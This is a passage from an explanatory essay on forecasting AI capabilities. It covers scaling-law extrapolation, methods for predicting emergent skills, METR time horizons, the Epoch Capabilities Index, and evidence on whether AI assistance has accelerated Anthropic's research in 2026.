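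Mittal argues that models must eventually fail on long tasks because no tested model reached perfect step accuracy. This is true for any fixed error rate above zero, but it doesn't show that the error rate has a lower limit above zero. If the error rate per step keeps halving, the length of task a model can complete keeps doubling, even though the error rate never reaches zero.

Even if the error rate has no floor, the need for much larger models can slow progress. The horizon is inversely proportional to the loss per step, −ln(p). If that loss fell with model size as slowly as the average loss on text in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, ten times the parameters would lengthen the horizon by only 19 percent, and doubling the horizon would take about 9,000 times the parameters. Rapid growth requires errors on the relevant steps to fall much faster than the average loss, as they did for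 GPT-3's sums, or gains from other sources, such as training models to reason.

In a middle case, the answer depends on what counts as a return. If every halving of the error rate takes ten times the compute, a thousand times the compute makes the horizon only eight times as long, so the return on each extra unit of compute falls steeply. But a developer who increases compute tenfold at regular intervals would still see the horizon double each time.

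Returns also diminish for a user whose tasks stay the same length. On a ten-step task, raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the success rate from 90 to 99 percent. Another tenfold cut in errors raises it only to 99.9 percent, although the horizon again grows tenfold.

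## Predicting a skill before it appears

Developers can usually forecast the loss of their next model fairly well before they train it. A particular skill is harder to forecast, especially when every existing model fails at it, because scores of zero show no trend to extend. Since 2022, researchers have tried to predict such skills with more flexible curves, finer measurements, smoother substitutes for the score, extra training for small models, and analysis of the network's internals.

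### Fitting a curve with a bend in it

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, kept the ordinary score and changed the formula. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and their formula joins several such lines with smooth bends, or breaks. With one break and no floor, it is

y = b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f).

Here y is a measure of error and x is whatever the developer increases, such as the number of parameters or training examples. The break comes at x = d, c₁ sets how much steeper the line is afterwards, and a small f makes the bend sharp. On 20 language tasks from an existing collection, the formula extrapolated best in 75 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the next best of the four alternatives.

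Four-digit addition was a harder test of the formula. Caballero and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on between 144 and 1,008 examples, averaging more than 1,000 runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at about 415 examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break. Even when they simulated the curve without random variation, as if they had done infinitely many runs, they needed points from about 415 examples upwards.

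The formula shows why earlier points help so little. Suppose c₁ is 5 and f is 0.1, which gives a sharp break. Halfway to the break, (x/d)^(1/f) is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the error is only 0.05 percent below the old line. At the break it is 29 percent below, and at twice that distance it is 97 percent below. A curve that breaks at 1,000 examples and one that breaks at 10,000 would therefore look the same in data up to 500 examples, but at 2,000 examples their errors would differ by a factor of 32. A gentle break gives more warning. If f is 1, the error halfway to the break is already 87 percent below the old line.

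The addition experiment varied the amount of training data, not the size of the model. The researchers also used GPT-3's published results on a few other tasks, fitting the scores of the seven smaller models to forecast the score of the largest. This worked in the examples they showed, but they say that many tasks would need considerably more than seven models, because scores vary more between random seeds when the forecast is based on model size rather than the amount of data.

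### Measuring success rates far below one percent

A model that scores zero on a test may still have a low but nonzero success rate. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil to measure such rates. The model answers the same problem repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, until it has been right r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The researchers set r to 1 or 2 and usually capped attempts at 100,000.

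Suppose a model solves a problem 0.1 percent of the time. On average it needs 1,000 attempts to succeed once, but there is a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that 1,000 attempts contain no successes. A tester who wants a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success needs about 3,000 attempts. Measuring the rate to within about 10 percent takes roughly 100 successes, or about 100,000 attempts.

Stopping at the first success takes far fewer samples, but the estimate is very noisy and tends to be too high. With a true rate of 0.1 percent, the average value of 1/K is about 0.7 percent, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias but requires at least two successes.

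To extrapolate, Hu and colleagues assumed that the loss on each token of the correct answer falls as a power of the number of parameters N. Adding up the losses, as in the formula for exact match, gives

success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α)),

where c and α are positive constants. If this is right, log(−log(success rate)) plotted against log N is a straight line, which small models can reveal while their scores still look like zero.

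Researchers trained two series of models and used those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion. The tasks included HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, and Emoji Movie, in which the model names the film that a row of emojis represents. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the results. For problems that small models almost never solved, they used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

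| Task | Training data | Actual rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | code | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | code and text | 4.279% | 4.402% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | code and text | 0.346% | 0.352% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie | code and text | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the first result, by far the best of the four. The forecasts also did not extend far in scale, since the largest model had 1.6 times the parameters of the next largest and about 2.5 times its training compute. Still, an ordinary test would have shown almost nothing on the last two tasks.

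GPT-3's published scores allow a rough check of the formula over a longer distance. On three-digit addition, a line through the models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters gives a forecast of about 2 percent for the largest model, which scored 80 percent. A line through the 6.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models gives 82 percent. One model past the bend was enough for a close forecast, at least with hindsight and this choice of formula. On four-digit addition, a line through the same two models gives 5 percent, but the largest model scored 26 percent. The two smaller models had solved only three and eight of the 2,000 problems, so the bend may have come later or the counts may have been too small to show it.

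Hu and colleagues found similar acceleration in their own models. Of eight tasks that require a model to follow an unusual pattern in the prompt, five had success rates that accelerated relative to the formula. The other three lacked data points for the smallest models, which never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers proved that a chain of steps cannot explain the acceleration if the success rate at each step follows the formula. In such a chain, the model improves on the easy steps first and is later limited by the hardest one, so its progress slows relative to the formula. They suggest instead that a network contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as models grow. Their curves fit this idea, but they did not look for the mechanisms.

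Measuring one mechanism precisely does little to help forecast the effects of another that is not yet dominant. PassUntil also does not work for multiple-choice tests, where guessing among four options is right 25 percent of the time.

### From compute to probability to accuracy

Large developers have mostly extrapolated measures that change more smoothly than accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the model's final loss on the company's own code. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was very close.

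The company also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval from models with at most a thousandth of the compute, and registered the forecast before training finished. It assumed that the average of −log(success rate) falls as a power of compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the plot for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

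The exclusion matters because a new skill would appear on problems that small models never solve, and the method needs small models that sometimes succeed. The report also describes a trend that reversed. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applied the same kind of formula, with an added floor, to the word problems in GSM8K. A version that treated parameters and training tokens separately fitted the data more closely overall. But its relative error was comparatively large for the model with the most compute, at the end of the curve that matters for forecasting.

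*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta first trained small models with up to 10²² operations of compute and fitted a line relating compute to the log-probability of the correct answers. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that log-probability to accuracy. Meta extended the line to the planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to predict the largest model's log-probability, and used the curve to convert that into a predicted accuracy. The forecast was only slightly too low.

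The first step extrapolated to 3,800 times the small models' compute, but the second required far less extrapolation. Meta fitted the S-shaped curve partly to its existing Llama 2 models, which had used much more compute than the small models and already did well on such questions. Meta therefore knew much of the upper part of the curve and had to predict where on it the new model would fall. If every existing model still scored at chance, there would be no rise in accuracy to fit a curve to.

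Both steps also assume that the link between probability and accuracy stays the same, but changes in the training data can change it. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2 on other languages, with or without some English mixed in. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on the new language but differed by up to seven percentage points on multiple-choice tests. In Basque, the version with English gained eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain. The version without English had quickly lost much of its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which was not visible in its loss.

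### Fine-tuning small models to bring the threshold forward

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where every available model still does no better than chance with few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning on examples of a task lets the skill appear in weaker models, and with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. The paper measures this shift and extrapolates back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, to predict how capable a model must be to show the skill without fine-tuning.

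They described a model's strength by its loss L on ordinary text, not by its size. Performance is flat until the loss drops below a threshold E and then rises in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D,

E = k × (ln D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are constants that the researchers estimate from many fine-tuned models. To illustrate, let k be 0.05, α be 1 and C be 1.70. Fine-tuning on 6,400 examples then puts the threshold at a loss of 2.14, and fine-tuning on 400 puts it at 2.00. A prompt with five examples puts it at 1.78. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.95 could observe the first two thresholds directly and forecast the third.

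Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed similarly when they had the same loss, so the method could use checkpoints from a single training run instead of a series of smaller, finished models. They tested it with the OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on four tests where larger models had already shown the skill. On all four, the forecast loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. In some cases, the forecast worked with models trained with only a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

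An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large error in compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes about 2.3 times the compute for a model with 1 billion parameters, but about nine times for one with 10 billion. The figures would be somewhat different for the OpenLLaMA models, but any curve with diminishing returns has this problem. The researchers therefore also calculated a range of plausible thresholds, which had a fairly long tail.

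The method also needs a set of training examples and a model strong enough to show the skill after fine-tuning. For a dangerous skill, finding that fine-tuning brings it out may be more useful than the forecast. If a few hundred examples are enough, anyone who can fine-tune the model may be able to produce the skill without waiting for a larger model.

### Watching for an internal precursor

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to predict a skill by monitoring a single network during training. The skill was induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the same pattern. Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, an attention head that attends to the previous token, forms first. Howe used the appearance of this head as a warning that induction would follow.

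The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. The networks differed only in their random seed, and they learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15 percent of the training steps before induction remaining, and it ranked the networks almost perfectly by when they would learn. A rule based on the training loss ranked them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when the jump had practically begun.

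Howe used half of these runs to set a forecast window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The skill appeared within that window in all 15 remaining runs. Howe then published the rule in a code repository before training new networks to test it. The forecast was correct in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

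A separate experiment showed that the fixed delay was partly luck. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters, the delay grew to 2.3 times its original length. Halving the number of examples per step had a similar effect. The delay was closer to a constant fraction of the time to the skill, so Howe replaced the rule with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. This was right in 5 of 5 new runs at another learning rate. Five runs are a small test, because a window that was right only 70 percent of the time would pass it about one time in six. The new window is also much wider. After an alarm at step 5,000, the old rule predicts that the skill will appear between steps 5,825 and 6,125, while the new one predicts between 5,550 and 6,800.

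An alarm is useful only if it does not go off when the skill will never appear. Howe trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. At first, the simple alarm correctly did not go off for these networks. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful even without induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 networks that could never learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early improvement in the network's behaviour at the same time as the internal signal. Across the study's 33 runs in which the network was prevented from learning the skill, the appropriate version of the alarm gave no false alarms.

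Few early-warning studies use such a strict test, but this one covers a single skill in very small models. Its sole author registered the predictions in his own public repository rather than with an outside body. The method also requires knowing the precursor in advance. The attention head also formed before induction in the larger Pythia and OLMo models, but each public training setup has too few runs to test forecasts for individual seeds. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for multi-digit addition in a model like GPT-3.

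### How reliable the forecasts are

Multiple-choice tests are among the most common measures of language models, and their scores are especially hard to predict one question at a time. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, with the rest going to words outside the options. The right option is the most probable of the four, so the model scores 1. A larger model gives the right option 0.04 but one of the wrong ones 0.05, so it scores 0 even though its probability for the right option is twice as high.

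In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed the weak link between compute and multiple-choice scores to such shifts among the wrong options. Accuracy usually followed compute least closely of the measures they compared. They suggested forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options too, but had not shown that this would work.

Schaeffer and colleagues' ARC Challenge results need not conflict with Meta's successful forecast on the same test. They correlated compute with the score on each question separately, while Meta forecast the average over all questions. Fluctuations on individual questions can cancel out in an average, but they don't always. Berti and colleagues describe work by Wu and Lo in which models got worse at hard questions before improving, while on easy ones they improved, got worse and improved again. The two trends offset each other for a while, so the average stayed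 flat, then rose suddenly when both turned upwards. Wu and Lo forecast the rise better by fitting easy and hard questions separately, but they needed results from existing models to sort the questions by difficulty.

No single substitute for accuracy has proved best in every case, so a forecaster would need to know in advance which one to use. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, from May 2026, compared ways to forecast OLMo-3-7B's later accuracy from earlier in its training. On ARC Challenge, a curve based on loss missed by 13 percentage points, an S-shaped curve by 7, and a curve based on finer measures of the model's predictions by 2. On the easier version of the test, the loss-based curve had the smallest error and the curve based on finer measures had the largest.

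We also can't learn much from successful examples about how often forecasts fail. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. On the others, accuracy may jump, fall or change direction as models grow. The figure depends on the tasks and on what counts as reliable, but it means that a good fit on one benchmark is weak evidence that another will scale predictably.

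Their 2026 experiments address an earlier step, forecasting the loss itself. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The main obstacle was tuning, the choice of settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no usable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

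This is encouraging for researchers with little money, since such small models are cheap to train. It also means that a scaling law can fail to appear because the small models were badly tuned, even though the underlying trend is smooth. But good tuning did not make distant forecasts reliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted separate laws to independent samples of 128 runs per size, the laws agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. A distant forecast depends mostly on the floor of the curve, which can't be estimated well from small models because they are still too far above it.

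The researchers encountered this when they compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing through each layer. The older version was worse at every size they tested. The fitted curves predicted that it would eventually overtake the newer one if each version had its own floor, but would remain worse if they shared one. A skill forecast based on such a curve is therefore uncertain even before anyone tries to convert loss into accuracy. Lourie and colleagues also assume that equal loss means equal skill only while the training data stay the same, and developers usually change the data from one generation to the next.

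## Whether broad measures of AI capability have jumped

Single skills are hard to forecast partly because each can improve suddenly and at a different time. A measure that combines many tasks should move more steadily, and it is more direct evidence of whether AI as a whole has ever jumped. Two such measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have long enough records to check. Both have risen faster since 2024 than before.

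### Why averages are smoother than single skills

Suppose an arithmetic test has the same number of problems for each answer length from one to ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. Its score on problems with n-digit answers is pⁿ, so its score on the whole test is the average of p, p², p³, ..., p¹⁰.

| Per-digit accuracy (p) | Average over 1 to 10 digits | 10 digits only |
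|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

From the first row to the last, the ten-digit score grows more than eightfold, while the average grows less than threefold. The answer length that improves fastest depends on p. A small gain in p raises scores most for four- and five-digit answers when p is 0.80, and for nine- and ten-digit answers when p is 0.90.

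Averaging smooths a curve only if the skills improve at different times, and those in OpenAI's arithmetic test mostly improved together. The average over the eight addition and subtraction tasks and two-digit multiplication is 2.5 percent at 2.7 billion parameters, 3.8 percent at 6.7 billion, 14.8 percent at 13 billion and 52.7 percent at 175 billion. This rise is gentler than that of three-digit subtraction alone, which went from 9 to 94 percent between the last two models, but it is still steep because the tasks draw on the same few abilities. A sudden rise in a broad average is therefore better evidence of a general change than a sudden rise in one score. But a smooth average can hide many jumps in single skills, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

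### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

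METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures. If human time enters as a logarithm, one can write the curve as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon. With β equal to 1, an agent with a horizon of four hours would complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

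The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, whereas horizon length in steps counts the agent's actions. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The model's chance of success averages about 50% at the horizon but varies widely from task to task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times come to each task without background, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project.

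### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years. At first every model fails them, and soon afterwards every good model passes. The research organisation Epoch AI joins many such tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

Here σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores.

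If an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, both with α equal to 2, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 would score 50, 88 and 98 percent on the easy one and 2, 12 and 50 percent on the hard one. Although each model is exactly one unit more capable than the last, progress appears to slow when measured only on the easy benchmark and to accelerate when measured only on the hard one.

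The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula doesn't include dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time, yet the best models' values did rise roughly along a straight line. Ho and colleagues also compared these values with METR's results and found that time horizon grew about exponentially with capability. They estimated that capability rose by 0.55 units a year, which corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold each year, or doubles about every four months.

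Epoch AI publishes the scores on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Equal steps are meant to represent equal improvements, but whether they do depends on the assumed shape of the curve, as it does for IQ scores. A single score also doesn't show what a model is especially good or bad at. In the 2025 data, Claude models did better on a programming test than expected from their overall capability, and worse on a test that involved images.

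### Steeper slopes since 2024

METR first estimated, in March 2025, that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The first row of the table combines the new estimates with older ones for pre-2023 models.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
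|---|---|---|---|
| from 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| from 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| from 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Growth is faster when measured from later starting points, which is consistent with a steepening trend. But the choice of tasks also affects the slope. The new set lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which makes the trend between them steeper.

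In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. The summary gives the earlier plot's doubling time as four months, close to the 131 days in the table. Models did much worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

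The best score on the Epoch index has also risen faster, by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, using only the earlier data each time, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts for the index, METR's horizon and a combined mathematics score. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so it remains unclear how fast progress is accelerating.

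The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. Also, only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a change could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

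### Bends, steps and years of progress

A change in slope moves scores away from the old trend gradually, while a jump moves them all at once, and the two are easy to confuse when there are few data points. Suppose the Epoch index had been rising by 8 points a year, jumped by 3 points in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and then rose by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the new line would meet the old one six months before the jump. An analyst who allowed for a change in slope but not a jump would therefore date the change to March 2024. This may be why Epoch AI's estimated break, in April 2024, comes before the models that supposedly caused it.

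These steps can be compared using AI Impacts' measure of a discontinuity, the number of years by which a gain ran ahead of the earlier trend. Its survey of several dozen historical trends found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons (energy in a given weight of explosive), the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858 (speed of a message across the ocean), and a ceramic discovered in 1987 (temperature at which materials superconduct). Some of the trends surveyed were ones where someone had already suspected a jump, so such events are rarer than the survey alone would imply.

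The table applies the measure to AI. The middle row uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with approximate scores read from a graph.

| Change | Points gained | Months taken | Months at the earlier pace | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini, June to September 2024 | 6.6 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026 | about 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
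| Two years at 15 points a year instead of 8 | 30 | 24 | 45 | 21 |

The 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138 points, so the gain in the first row could be from about two to nine months of extra progress. The gain in the last row is the largest, but it was not a discontinuity, because many models came out during those two years and each was only slightly ahead of the one before. Someone who tested models only in April 2024 and April 2026 would have recorded a jump equal to almost two years of progress.

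All three figures are far below a century, and even far below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its threshold for a smaller discontinuity. But thresholds measured in years of progress are very hard to reach in a field that moves this fast. At METR's slowest rate, 3.6 times a year, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by nearly 400,000. A model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that could do tasks that take about 200 working years. The lack of a ten-year discontinuity therefore does not mean that AI's steps have had small effects, and losing four months can matter a good deal to people who had planned on that time.

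### The model that ran ahead

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the clearest recent candidate for a jump in capability level. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's version of the index had been rising by about 15.7 points a year. The estimated pace since then depends heavily on which model starts the new trend. Starting at the previous model, Opus 4.6, gives 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old pace. Starting one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, gives 28.8 points a year, less than twice the old pace.

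Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- the result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging on the index;
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which brings later progress forward but is hard to repeat;
- models had begun to learn general skills for long tasks, so that further gains would come faster;
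- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Its score was roughly on trend when outsiders converted it to Epoch AI's public scale. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details secret. Opus 4.7, which followed within days, was back on the earlier trend.

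Todd also wrote that if Mythos was as far ahead as Anthropic's index suggested, its 80 percent time horizon should be around six hours. Todd later reported that the best measured value passed three hours in April, and that in October six hours was still a forecast for the end of the year. So Mythos apparently improved on the old trend by less than its index score implied.

### Why Anthropic sped up

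METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed the dispute in November 2026. Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

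If the pace did double for a year, Anthropic ended that year about a year ahead of its old trend. That would be a change in the rate of progress, not a sudden jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump at Mythos, with no change of pace, could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased models above the old trend line rule this out.

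*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing as before, better methods must arrive three times as fast for the total to double if they used to supply half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two thirds. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and compute for experiments does not change, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty at each stage, and for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra estimates that doubling progress takes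 AI assistance equivalent to researchers working about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

Such reports are weak evidence. In the spring, Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated the true figure at 1.6. An earlier METR study had also found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. Under the same simple model, a fourfold gain in labour would make overall progress only 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

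The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have begun to benefit from reasoning training later than its rivals did. Progress in its models would then steepen in 2025 and 2026, as it did across the field in 2024, even without help from AI researchers. METR's estimated speed-up falls from about 2 to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, which would make sense if part of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up. The estimate would also fall if Anthropic were using AI more effectively than the others, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

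Future progress should help distinguish the two explanations, because the benefit of catching up runs out, whereas help from AI should grow as the models improve. For now, outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for favouring AI assistance as the explanation, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The evidence for the speed-up itself is stronger, although estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. The figure of 80 percent is a tentative judgment by people who saw the data.

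### What the measures miss

METR's time-horizon estimates are least certain for the strongest models. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A sudden jump beyond 16 hours would have been almost impossible to distinguish from steady growth.

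Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the trend less than they affect individual time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If all tasks take half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. The trend would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks, for example because METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

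Human time may also be an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard the tasks are for 26 AI systems and found almost no increase in difficulty between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through this easier range at about the time the trend steepened. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of five or six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine months later, had one of about an hour. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore reflect the uneven difficulty of the tasks rather than faster improvement in the models. But horizons kept growing quickly beyond 30 minutes. Opus 4.5, released another nine months later,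 reached 320 minutes, a doubling about every 113 days. The Epoch index, which doesn't use human times, also steepened.

A more basic objection is that the benchmark tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. For the same models at an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, compared with about 12 minutes inside OpenAI. The internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks would predict.

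The long figures were converted from another scale and extend well past the range in which METR trusts its own measurements, so conversion error may explain part of the gap. Tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as an unclear request, may explain another part. Suppose that 15 percent of workplace tasks are impossible for such reasons. A model then has to complete 94 percent of the rest to succeed on 80 percent overall. On the curve given earlier, with β equal to 1, this shortens the 80 percent horizon from a quarter of the 50 percent horizon to a sixteenth. This factor of 4 leaves most of Naam's factor of 33 unexplained.

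METR largely agrees that benchmarks overstate how well agents do real work. It describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. If this gap is constant, the trend in METR's data would still hold, with real work some years behind, but if it is widening, as Naam reports, the benchmarks would overstate the pace of progress as well as the level. The widening is the more serious of Naam's two claims, but four months of data from two companies are too little to establish it.

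### How forecasters did

In early 2025, forecasters had two trends to extrapolate from, the long one since 2019 and a faster one that had lasted barely a year. Most gave too little weight to the faster one.

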